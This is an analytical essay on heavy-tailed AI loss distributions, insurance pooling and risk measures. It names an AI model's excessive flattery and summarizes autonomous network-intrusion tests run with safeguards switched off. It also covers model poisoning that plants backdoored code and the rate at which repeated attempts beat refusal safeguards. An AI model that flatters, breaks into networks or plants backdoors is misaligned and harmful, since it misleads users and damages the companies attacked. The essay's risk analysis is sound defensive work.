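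The epidemic estimate also comes from only 25 events above the threshold. Its standard error implies a 95 percent interval for the tail index of about 0.4 to 1.7, so the mean could be finite even without an upper limit on deaths. Álvaro Corral reanalyzed the data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2021) and found that a lognormal distribution could explain them equally well.

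Another objection is that fitting a single tail to 2,000 years of war assumes that the underlying process has not changed. In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård tested this assumption on 95 wars between states since 1816. They found evidence that battle deaths shifted downward, most likely around 1950. Cirillo and Taleb had found no clear trend in the time between large conflicts, but that is a different test, and it has little power to detect a trend when such conflicts are rare.

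### The estimates side by side

| Study | What it measures | Sample | Model or method | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities stolen | 956 breaches | Power law | 0.7 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records lost | 619 large breaches | Pareto with a maximum | 0.57, falling to 0.37 |
| Edwards and colleagues | Records lost | 2,253 breaches | Lognormal | None |
| Eling and colleagues | Records lost | 3,564 breaches | Rank and size | 0.43 to 0.50 |
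| Eling and Wirfs | Cyber losses in money | 1,579 losses | Generalized Pareto | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Eling and colleagues | Cyber losses in money | 7,912 losses | Rank and size | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | Cyber losses in money | 60,985 losses | Lognormal with a generalized Pareto tail | 1.24 |
| *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* | Companies affected | More than 150 events | Power law | 0.74 |
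| Moscadelli | Bank losses in money | About 47,000 losses | Generalized Pareto | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Eling and colleagues | Other operational losses in money | 18,287 losses | Rank and size | 1.05 to 1.11 |
| Clauset and Woodard | Deaths from terrorism | 13,274 attacks | Power law, resampled | About 1.4 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths in wars | 565 conflicts | Generalized Pareto, stretched data | Below 1 |
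| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths in epidemics | 72 epidemics | Generalized Pareto, stretched data | About 0.62 |

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them share data. Edwards et al. and Eling et al. both use breaches listed by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American nonprofit. There is also less evidence than the sample sizes suggest, because only the largest losses determine the tail index.

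### Which AI losses resemble these?

The analogy is strongest when AI changes who or what starts an incident but not what the victim can lose. A criminal may use a cloned voice to obtain a fraudulent payment, an AI agent may break into a company's network, or a faulty model may halt a company's orders. In each case the loss depends largely on the victim's bank balance, data or daily revenue, as it would if a person or ordinary software were responsible. In Eling and colleagues' study, the malicious losses best match fraud and intrusion, and the negligent losses, which include system errors, best match software failure. An index near 1 is therefore a reasonable starting point for these AI losses, though the true value could be well above or below that.

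One such channel is enough to give AI losses as a whole a heavy tail, so evidence that most AI incidents are minor does not rule one out. Suppose 5 percent of AI incidents are intrusions that cost at least $100,000, with a tail index of 0.9, and no other incident costs more than $10 million. About one AI incident in 80,000 would then cost more than $1 billion, and the mean cost of all AI incidents would be infinite.

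Many AI harms don't pass through these channels. The cost of a discriminatory lending model depends on how many people it assesses and for how long. The cost of a chatbot's false statement, or of its part in a user's death, depends on court rulings and how many similar cases follow. The size of copyright claims depends on how many works a company used and the damages the law allows for each. These losses could also have heavy tails, particularly if a few products have most of the users, but cyber records don't provide an estimate of their tail index.

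The records of mass deaths are an even weaker guide. The terrorism estimate reflects the weapons that attackers had between 1968 and 2007, and the epidemics were natural. If AI helped people make more dangerous weapons, it would change the process that produced those records. None of the records includes a lasting loss of human control over an AI system.

Records of past attacks also reflect what the attackers wanted. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides attackers into those who seek profit and those who want to do as much damage as possible. Profit-seekers usually have no reason to destroy the systems they steal from. Suppose a share p of attacks comes from the destructive group and each of these causes a fixed loss M, while every other attack causes a smaller loss. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst share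 p of attacks or any smaller share, is then M. Losses from profit-seeking attacks do not affect it, although they make up nearly all of the record.

The paper concludes that estimates from past incidents are biased because of attackers' incentives, not simply because the samples are small. Within its model, though, a long enough record would include destructive attacks in the right proportion, so the problem is one of sample size. If 1 in 1,000 attacks were destructive, a record of 500 would have a 61 percent chance of containing none. The bias is more serious if destructive attackers have so far lacked the skill to succeed and AI provides it, because even a very long record from before that change would then understate p.

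## What could make AI losses heavy-tailed, and does pooling them help?

AI incident records are too sparse to show the tail of the loss distribution, and older records may come from a process that AI is changing. Another approach is to ask how very large losses could arise. Many customers may depend on one model, a system may pass a threshold and suddenly behave differently, or new capabilities may make larger losses possible. Any of these could make the past average and variance a poor guide to future losses, but not all of them would produce a power-law tail.

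### Many customers, one model

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault at one of them could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a problem for insurers, who normally rely on their customers not all having large losses in the same year.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the risk that remains. In an ordinary period, each policy has its own independent loss, Y_id. With probability q, a shared failure happens and each policy has the loss Y_sys instead. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

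q(1 − q)(E[Y_sys] − E[Y_id])²,

where E stands for the mean. With enough policies, individual differences cancel out, and the average settles near one of two values, E[Y_id] in an ordinary period and E[Y_sys] in a bad one. The formula is the variance of a quantity that takes those two values, and adding policies does nothing to reduce it.

Most of the numbers here come from a hypothetical example that the reinsurer Gen Re published in August 2026. An insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each covering up to $2 million. About 2 percent of policyholders have an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer expects to pay $50 million a year. But 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant. If an attacker poisoned the assistant's underlying model so that it recommended code with a hidden backdoor, then used the backdoor against all 4,000 at once, the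 insurer could owe $8 billion, while it collects $150 million a year in premiums.

Gen Re gives no probability for this event because there are no past events like it to estimate one from. Suppose the probability is 1 percent a year and every affected policy pays in full. The mean loss per policy is then $5,000 in an ordinary year and $800,000 in a bad one. The formula gives a standard deviation of about $79,000 per policy, six times the overall mean of $13,000. If every ordinary claim cost exactly $250,000, the independent differences would contribute only about $350 to the standard deviation. Expanding to a million policies would cut the $350 to $35 but leave the $79,000 unchanged.

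A ten-year record would have a 90 percent chance of containing no shared failure. In that case, the insurer would calculate a standard deviation of around $350, less than 1/200 of the true value.

This badly understates catastrophic risk, but the tail is not heavy in the power-law sense, because the insurer can never owe more than about $8 billion. Its customers could lose more than their policies cover. Trout and colleagues say dependence on a few suppliers creates "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions". Such dependence certainly allows very large losses, but a power law would also require shared failures to vary enormously in size. They might if a few suppliers had most of the customers, thousands had very few, and all were about equally likely to fail.

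The concentration is well documented, but an AI catastrophe resulting from it is still hypothetical. Trout and colleagues mention a flaw that could have exposed customer data through every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. They also describe a 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI withdrew a week later. Security researchers found most of the known weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale. Ordinary software has caused more harm, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted Delta.

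Most application developers keep a backup with another model provider, which protects them against an outage. The backup would not remove a backdoor from code they had already installed. It also would not help with another of Trout and colleagues' examples, a court ruling that makes every company using AI agents liable for more of the harm the agents cause.

### Crossing a threshold

Some systems change abruptly when a condition passes a critical level, as when a beam buckles under a growing weight. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies a mathematical model of such jumps to AI. A randomly varying control parameter a represents something like computing power, autonomy or the strength of an attack. Below a critical value a_c, the AI system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system moves to a new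 state x, causing a loss of x^p for some power p.

Perrier argues that the losses then have a Pareto-like tail. Whether they do depends on how x behaves just above the threshold, and Perrier allows for two possibilities.

One possibility is that x is proportional to (a − a_c)^(−m), with m positive, so the new state is most extreme right at the threshold. The loss then exceeds y only if a falls in a narrow band just above a_c, whose width is proportional to y^(−1/(mp)). If a is about equally likely to fall anywhere near the threshold, the chance of exceeding y is proportional to that width, so the losses have a power-law tail with α = 1/(mp). With m = 1/2 and p = 2, α is 1 and the mean is infinite. Ordinary randomness can therefore produce a heavy tail, but only if barely crossing the threshold is far worse than going well past it, and few AI failures seem likely to work that way.

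The other possibility is that x grows like (a − a_c)^m. The loss then exceeds y only if a exceeds a_c by more than an amount proportional to y^(1/(mp)), so the tail of the losses comes from the distribution of a. If a has a power-law tail with index β, the losses have one with index β/(mp). If a has an upper limit, so do the losses, and if a has an exponential tail, the losses don't follow a power law. Perrier's worked example, the "fold", is of this type with m = 1/2. Its new state starts at zero, next to the safe state, and moves away gradually, so there is no jump.

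The paper's main theorem mixes the two cases. It equates the chance of a loss above y with the chance that a exceeds a_c + η(y), where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. This would make an arbitrarily large loss as likely as crossing the threshold a_c. The proof later uses an η(y) that grows with y, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

Perrier calls this a toy model and offers no data on AI losses. The paper cites "scaling laws", which are power laws relating a model's test error to its size and the computing power used to train it. These describe smooth improvement in performance and don't show how often harms of different sizes occur. Even without a power law, a jump to one fixed, very large loss would still matter, because the record before the first crossing would contain no sign of it.

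### Capabilities that outgrow the record

Growing capability has the best evidence of the three mechanisms, but that evidence comes from tests of what AI systems can do, not from losses they have caused. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also broke into a simulated industrial control system that had defeated every earlier model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, so the gains were not limited to one family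 of models.

The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

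Another evaluator, Irregular, also found a large jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17 to 39 percent, though neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

The institute ran its tests with the models' safeguards switched off. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attacker using the public version would have a harder time.

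Even so, cheap and capable attackers could change the tail of cyber losses as well as their frequency. Suppose the amounts that companies have at stake follow a power law with an index of 1, but a company with ten times as much at stake is only a third as likely to be successfully attacked because it can afford better defenses. The losses then have an index of about 1.5. If AI lets attackers break into large companies as easily as small ones, the index falls to 1 and the mean becomes infinite. With a minimum loss of $100,000, the loss exceeded in 1 of every 1,000 successful attacks rises from $10 million to $100 million.

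The index could also rise. Anthropic at first restricted access to Mythos so that defenders could fix their systems, and large companies may gain more from AI-assisted defense than small ones do. A change in either direction makes an estimate of the tail out of date, possibly before enough large losses have occurred to produce one. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would be an eightfold increase during a one-year insurance policy.

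### When pooling makes things worse

Pooling doesn't help when a shared failure makes losses happen together. It can also fail to help when losses are independent, if their tails are heavy enough. For Pareto losses, this happens when the tail index α is 1 or less, which is also when the mean is infinite.

Suppose n companies agree to split their total losses equally. Each is then exposed to the losses of all n companies but pays only 1/n of each loss. For a company's share to exceed some large amount x, one loss generally has to exceed nx, and for a Pareto distribution with tail index α, that is n^α times less likely than a loss above x. So pooling multiplies the chance of paying more than x by about n × n^(−α), or n^(1−α). With 10,000 companies, the chance falls by a factor of 100 if α is 1.5 but only by 60 percent if α is 1.1. If α is 0.7, it becomes 16 times as large.

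If two companies each face losses with α = 0.5 and a minimum of $1 million, a company on its own pays more than x million dollars with probability 1/√x. If they share their losses, each pays more than x million with probability √(2x − 1)/x. The second probability is √(2 − 1/x) times the first, and this factor is greater than 1 whenever x is greater than 1. Sharing therefore makes each company more likely to pay more than any given amount above the minimum. The table compares this with α = 2.

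| Chance of paying more than | α = 2, alone | α = 2, shared | α = 0.5, alone | α = 0.5, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 25% | 28% | 71% | 87% |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.62% | 32% | 44% |
| $100 million | 0.01% | 0.0051% | 10% | 14% |

The variance is infinite in both cases, so infinite variance alone does not make pooling harmful. When α is 2, the mean is $2 million, and sharing brings payments closer to it. This makes payments slightly above $2 million more common and very large ones rarer. When α is 0.5, payments have no finite mean to approach.

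In *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that for independent Pareto losses with α of 1 or less, splitting the losses more evenly raises the chance of exceeding any given level above the minimum. Rustam Ibragimov proved a version of this result for stable distributions with infinite means in 2005. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore refuse to share such risks, whether or not they are risk-averse. If independent losses have a finite mean, however, every risk-averse person prefers to share them more evenly. In a market model that Chen and Wang review, companies with infinite-mean losses never share them, and at most swap one whole risk for another.

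When losses have an infinite mean, the usual effect of correlation is also reversed. If the two companies' losses are always identical, sharing changes nothing, so when α is 0.5 each company still has a 10 percent chance of paying more than $100 million. That is lower than the 14 percent chance when they share independent losses. When α is 2, the chance is higher with identical losses (0.01 percent) than with independent ones (0.0051 percent).

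### What a cap changes

Wealth and population are finite, so the true mean loss is finite too, but it can depend mostly on the largest possible loss, as in the first section's example. The table uses a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7 and a minimum loss of $1 million. One version of the cap assumes larger losses can't happen, and the other counts them as equal to the cap.

| Cap | Mean if larger losses never happen | Mean if larger losses count as the cap | Standard deviation if they count as the cap |
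|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $16 million | $24 million | $108 million |
| $1 trillion | $145 million | $208 million | $9.9 billion |
| $100 trillion | $584 million | $835 million | $197 billion |

The median is about $2.7 million in every row. Raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, multiplies the mean by 4 and the standard deviation by 20. (The cap matters here in much the same way as the floor under consumption in Weitzman's dismal theorem.)

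Even if losses never exceed $1 trillion, half of the $145 million mean comes from losses above $100 billion. About 1 incident in 4,000 is that large, so a record of 1,000 incidents has a 78 percent chance of containing none.

Capping losses eventually makes pooling work again, but it can take a great many policies. With a $1 trillion cap, an insurer would need about 220,000 independent policies to reduce the standard deviation of the average loss to a tenth of the mean. With a $100 trillion cap, it would need 5.5 million.

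With fewer policies, pooling can still raise the chance of a large loss. Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, proved this for capped versions of symmetric stable distributions. When α is 0.85, the cap must be about 2,700 times the 1-in-100 loss for their formula to guarantee that sharing between two parties raises that loss. They caution that the formula relies on rough bounds and that much lower caps may be enough.

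For Pareto losses, much lower caps are enough. Chen and colleagues observe that a cap matters only if some loss reaches it. If n companies share losses equally, each then pays at least 1/n of the cap. The cap therefore doesn't change the chance that a company pays more than any given amount below that level, and for those amounts pooling infinite-mean Pareto losses is as harmful as it is without a cap. With two companies and a $1 trillion cap, this holds for every amount from the minimum loss up to $500 billion.

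With the cap, sharing does make the very worst outcome less likely. Suppose two companies have losses with α = 0.5 and a cap of $1 billion. Sharing still raises each company's chance of paying more than $100 million from 10 to 14 percent, but it lowers the chance of paying the full $1 billion from 3.2 to 0.1 percent, because both losses would have to reach the cap.

Whether to pool then depends on how much the worst outcomes matter. Ibragimov and Walden point out that anyone who is risk-averse about all losses up to the cap should pool, even if pooling raises their 1-in-100 loss. A company that would go bankrupt at $100 million may prefer not to pool, because others would bear any loss beyond that point.

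### What makes the tail thinner

People can also cap losses below the world's wealth. If an AI agent's permissions prevent it from causing more than $10 million of damage, the mean in the example above falls to $4.3 million. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent's risk only when the agent has a defined role and bounded permissions. Their theorem assumes a maximum loss B and requires a number of past cases proportional to B⁴, so doubling B multiplies that number by 16 if nothing else changes.

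Permissions can limit one agent's damage without limiting the damage from a shared failure. If 4,000 companies each have an agent that can lose at most $2 million, a failure shared by all the agents can still cost $8 billion.

Fast detection instead stops losses before they grow. Suppose the damage from an attack doubles every day until someone stops it, and the chance of stopping it is the same each day. The final losses then follow a Pareto distribution whose index, α, is the rate of detection divided by the rate of growth. If detection takes two days on average, α is 0.72 and the mean is infinite. If it takes one day, α is 1.44 and the mean is finite. The tail is thinner still if larger attacks are easier to notice. Attackers can lower α by making the damage spread faster.

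Some experimental evidence suggests that monitoring reduces large losses. Xu and colleagues took 1,000 real records of AI agents working on code and simulated a system that called for a review or a restricted environment when an agent's actions looked costly enough. This cut the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent. However, the researchers used their own rules to assign the dollar losses, and 1,000 records contain little information about 1-in-a-million events. A control that cuts every loss by 72 percent would also leave the tail index unchanged. To make the tail thinner, it has to cut larger losses by a larger percentage.

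Patches can reduce the danger of relying on one model, because a provider can often fix a fault for every customer at once. This helps most if the provider finds the fault before an attacker does.

AI companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four fifths. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder. Refusals reduce the number of attacks but do not limit the damage from one that succeeds.

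## What should be reported instead of a mean and a variance?

Few organizations seem to report AI harm as a mean and a variance. Regulators and AI companies mostly use thresholds and scenarios, while insurers start from an average loss and cap their payouts.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk. They also estimate each risk's probability and severity, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the promise to set thresholds with the companies' own frameworks. Those frameworks use capability thresholds, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains. For example, a company tests whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and adds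 security and safeguards if the model is close to being able to. Such a test doesn't measure how much harm to expect. In nuclear power and aviation, by contrast, government agencies commonly define an acceptable level of risk, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* reports.

Many risk managers grade likelihood and impact on a grid called a risk matrix. In *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, Enríquez (2025) considers such grids ineffective and simulates losses in dollars instead. Insurers base premiums on the average claim, but CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that AI losses have no stable average. Its examples range from a loss of 812 Canadian dollars over Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

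The expected loss is therefore the closest thing to a mean-variance summary in common use, and it conveys even less.

### An "AI value at risk" without the tail

In Enríquez's example, criminals poison the data behind a selection system so that it favors men. The inputs are minimum, most likely and maximum values, such as one, five and ten attacks a year. In 1,000 simulations, the average yearly loss is $55,884, the 10th percentile is $30,743 and the 90th is $87,879.

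Enríquez finds the simulated distribution unstable at both ends, so he drops everything below the 10th percentile and above the 90th. He calls the 95th percentile of what remains, $81,589, the worst annual loss. That is only the 86th percentile of the full distribution (10 + 0.95 × 80), so about one simulated year in seven has a larger loss.

Trimming does little harm in this example, because the inputs allow at most ten attacks costing at most $22,000 each. The instability is sampling noise that more simulations would reduce. With a heavy tail, the same trimming would remove much of the risk. The worst tenth of losses makes up 46 percent of the total for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, and 68 percent with α = 1.2. The trimmed losses would also have a finite mean and variance even if the true losses did not.

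### One portfolio, several measures

Suppose an insurer covers AI agents at many companies and sees 1,000 incidents a year. Of these, 990 are routine, with an average cost of $10,000 and a maximum of $100,000. The other ten are serious, and their costs follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100,000 and α = 1.2.

The insurer has to estimate α from ten years of records, which contain 100 serious losses. Even if the estimate is exactly right, its 95 percent interval runs from 0.96 to 1.44.

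In a typical record of this length, the largest loss is about $4.6 million, the mean is about $13,000 and the standard deviation is about $70,000. A reader who assumed a normal distribution would put the 1-in-10,000 loss at about $270,000, which is 17 times too low. The table gives some alternatives to the mean and variance, with their values at the center and ends of the interval for α.

| Measure | α = 1.44 | α = 1.2 | α = 0.96 |
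|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-1,000 loss | $490,000 | $680,000 | $1.1 million |
| 1-in-10,000 loss | $2.4 million | $4.6 million | $12 million |
| 1-in-a-million loss | $60 million | $215 million | $1.5 billion |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 in 10,000 | $8 million | $28 million | infinite |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 690 |

The 1-in-1,000 loss is the easiest to estimate, because the record contains about ten larger ones. For the 1-in-a-million loss, the insurer has to rely on the model. Readers may also mistake a 1-in-10,000 loss for one that happens once in 10,000 years, but with 1,000 incidents a year, it happens about once a decade.

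A 1-in-N loss also leaves out any loss even slightly rarer than 1 in N, which makes it easy to manipulate. Suppose two AI systems each have a 0.6 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss and otherwise cause none. Each system's 1-in-100 loss is zero. Together they have a 1.2 percent chance of at least one such loss, so their combined 1-in-100 loss is $1 billion. A company could keep this risk out of its reports by putting each system in a separate subsidiary.

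Expected shortfall reflects the size of the worst losses because it averages all losses beyond a cutoff. But estimating it takes more data than estimating the cutoff, and in a record of 10,000 incidents the average of the worst 1 in 10,000 is just the largest loss. Expected shortfall calculated from a sample is also always finite, even when the true value is infinite. Anyone who wants a lower estimate can assume a thinner tail or a lower cap on losses, so a report should state both assumptions.

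The probability of exceeding a fixed loss threshold is defined even when the mean is infinite, and the threshold can match a legal definition. The last row of the table uses the $1 billion threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law's threshold for deaths and injuries would need a separate estimate. But $1 billion is more than 200 times the largest loss in a typical record, and the table's estimates of this probability differ by a factor of 83.

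A threshold also treats a $1.1 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss alike. Whether losses exceed it depends on what counts as one incident. If a fault in a shared model costs 2,000 companies $600,000 each, it could be counted as either one $1.2 billion catastrophe or 2,000 losses far below the threshold.

The tail index, α, measures how quickly losses become rarer as they grow, but not how large they are. If every serious loss were 1,000 times as large, α would still be 1.2. The estimate also depends on where the analyst chooses to start the tail, so the index should be reported with its uncertainty interval, the threshold and the number of losses above it.

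An exceedance curve, which plots the chance of a loss above each amount, is the best default. Readers can find any 1-in-N loss or threshold probability on it, and the area under it is the mean. Its main danger is that a smooth line looks equally reliable at every loss size. The insurer should mark $4.6 million as the point where its data end, and beyond that show a range of curves instead of a single line.

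### Does expected shortfall track utility better than variance?

In 2012, Markowitz challenged advocates of other risk measures to show that theirs track expected utility better than variance does. He knew of no tests of how well any measure except variance tracks it, though he thought such tests would not be especially hard to run.

Expected shortfall provides part of an answer. If two systems have finite mean losses, and the first system's expected shortfall is no higher than the second's at every level, from the very worst cases to the average of all cases, then every risk-averse person will consider the first at least as good. This is a standard theorem, and its converse is also true. A lower variance does not guarantee that every risk-averse person will consider a system at least as good.

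Expected shortfall at a single level is not a reliable way to rank systems either. In the earlier comparison of system A, a coin flip, with system B, a 1-in-100 disaster, the ranking depended on what share of outcomes, counting from the worst, was averaged. Risk-averse people can also disagree about these two systems, since the firm with logarithmic utility should choose A but one with quadratic utility would choose B. Reporting expected shortfall at several levels lets readers see that the choice depends on their own aversion to large losses.

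Expected shortfall also has an advantage when α is between 1 and 2, because it is finite while the variance is not.

### Inventing the missing events

All these measures need either a record or a model, and the worst AI losses may be of kinds that have never occurred. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose filling the gap with detailed stories and having insurance underwriters price them. The process has five steps:

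1. An agency writes a narrative of one catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have stopped it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often the event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also keep track of real incidents and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the real and imagined risks into one estimate.
5. It publishes the narrative and the estimate, then starts again with a new story.

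Keeping the writers and underwriters separate is meant to stop a vivid story from inflating its own probability.

The mathematics is a compound Poisson model, in which events arrive independently at a steady rate and each causes a random loss. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the size of one loss. If events of one kind happen λ times a year on average, and their losses have mean ξ and standard deviation σ, the yearly total has mean λξ and variance λ(σ² + ξ²).

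Suppose real incidents cost $16 million a year on average, as in the portfolio above. Underwriters add two scenarios, a $2 billion failure expected once in 200 years and a $200 billion catastrophe expected once in 5,000 years. These add $10 million and $40 million a year, for a total of $66 million. If the underwriters had put the catastrophe at once in 500 years, the total would be $426 million. Experience would hardly help them choose between the two estimates, because even a 1-in-500-year event has a 98 percent chance of not happening in a given decade.

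Carpenter and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that even biased speculation beats none if it produces new scenarios. If the true frequency of the catastrophe is once in 5,000 years, ignoring it understates the average yearly loss by $40 million, while estimating it at once in 500 years overstates the average by $360 million. In discussing "hyperanxiety", they recognize that inflated estimates could lead a regulator to delay or ban AI without good reason. They also acknowledge that writers may favor familiar or dramatic events, that real disasters can set off others, and that a misaligned AI might choose actions nobody had imagined.

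The method is meant for catastrophes, but the paper's worked formula values it by how much it improves estimates of the mean and variance. The formula also assumes a risk-neutral policymaker, who cares only about the average. The variance formula fails if losses have an α of 2 or less. An exceedance curve would make better use of the same estimates. In the example, the two scenarios imply a 0.52 percent yearly chance of losing at least $2 billion and a 0.02 percent yearly chance of losing at least $200 billion. These figures show the two risks separately, which the $66 million average does not.

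The United States already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. Each year, the Treasury sends insurers a hypothetical attack scenario and asks what it would cost them (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centers in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario involving nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

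One proposal is to create an AI version of the terrorism program, which costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. This would be a cheap way to learn about severity. But the exercise mainly estimates what an attack would cost if it happened, so it would help much less with frequency, the number that changed the total from $66 million to $426 million.

### Borrowing a distribution

The other approach, from *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses loss data from similar work done without AI. The analyst divides a process into stages, fits a distribution to each, and replaces some of them with versions for AI. The analyst then chooses how strongly the stages depend on one another and simulates the whole process many times.

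In the paper's invented delivery business, warehouse workers take 10 units of time on average to pick an order. An AI system usually takes 8, but has a 2 percent chance of a failure whose length follows a Pareto distribution. The table shows the results, in units of cost or time, when AI takes over forecasting, picking and delivery.

| | Without AI | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.97 | 11.83 |
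| 1-in-20 loss | 42.84 | 30.58 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 in 20 | 50.45 | 63.09 |

A manager who saw only the first two rows would choose AI, but the third row is a reason to hesitate. In a second simulation, which used a different model of how failures spread, AI was worse on all three measures.

These results come from the modeler's assumptions, which can easily be wrong. For example, the forecasting stage is meant to have a small chance of an extreme error, but those errors average only 3.7, while the AI's ordinary errors average about 8 in absolute size. The supposed extremes are therefore usually smaller than the ordinary errors.

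As the earlier example of this method showed, the result depends heavily on the experts' choice of tail shape, ξ. It also depends on their guess at the chance of an extreme failure. Lowering that chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the 1-in-100,000 loss from $23 million to $10 million if ξ is 0.3, and from $313 million to $49 million if ξ is 0.8. New data will correct such guesses only slowly. Even a failure with a 2 percent chance of occurring in each trial has a 13 percent chance of not appearing in 100 trials, and estimating the tail of its losses would take many failures. Until there are enough data, a report should show results for several plausible values and name who chose them.

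### Who pays for the tail?

A measure of one party's losses can look reassuringly low because others bear the largest losses. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI has reportedly obtained only about $300 million of cover. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, which eliminates the insurer's loss but doesn't reduce the harm. One insurer's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

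For losses too large for private insurers, CSIS recommends a public backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear plants. Each operator has its own insurance, the industry shares the cost of larger losses, and the government backs both. CSIS cites an AI version sketched by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and its co-authors, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

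The average yearly cost of a layer is the area under the exceedance curve between the layer's lower and upper limits, multiplied by the number of incidents a year. Suppose a whole industry has 100 times as many incidents as the earlier portfolio. The table divides the average yearly cost of its serious incidents among four payers.

| Part of each loss | Who pays | α = 1.44 | α = 1.2 | α = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
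| Up to $25 million | Insurers | $307 million | $434 million | $718 million |
| $25 million to $500 million | AI companies | $15 million | $75 million | $397 million |
| $500 million to $20 billion | Industry pool | $4 million | $48 million | $559 million |
| Above $20 billion | Government | $1 million | $44 million | infinite |

The insurers' cost varies by a factor of 2.3 across the plausible values of α, and the pool's by a factor of about 130. The government's share could be trivial or, without a cap on losses, infinite. Insurers could reasonably be satisfied with their own averages while the public took on a risk that nobody had measured. CSIS therefore wants a national incident database before Congress sets the details of a backstop.

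The amount of capital an insurer needs is also highly uncertain if its policies have no limits. Suppose the insurer with the original portfolio wants enough capital to cover its largest loss in all but one year in 200. It needs $56 million if α is 1.2, but anywhere from $20 million to $275 million across the interval for α. If it holds $20 million and α is 0.96, its chance of a larger loss is about 6 percent a year.

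A company's own loss figures may leave out harm that the company could not pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurer, explains that a firm with limited assets has less incentive to prevent large losses. It suggests requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, not routine ones. A report meant for public decisions should therefore count the whole harm and then list who would pay each part.

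### Where a mean and a variance still work

The mean and variance are enough to set a budget for the 990 routine incidents in the portfolio, which are frequent, capped and, by assumption, independent. Each incident costs $10,000 on average and $100,000 at most, so the yearly total averages $9.9 million, with a standard deviation of at most about $1 million. The total is close to normally distributed, so even a 1-in-1,000 year would cost only about $13 million.

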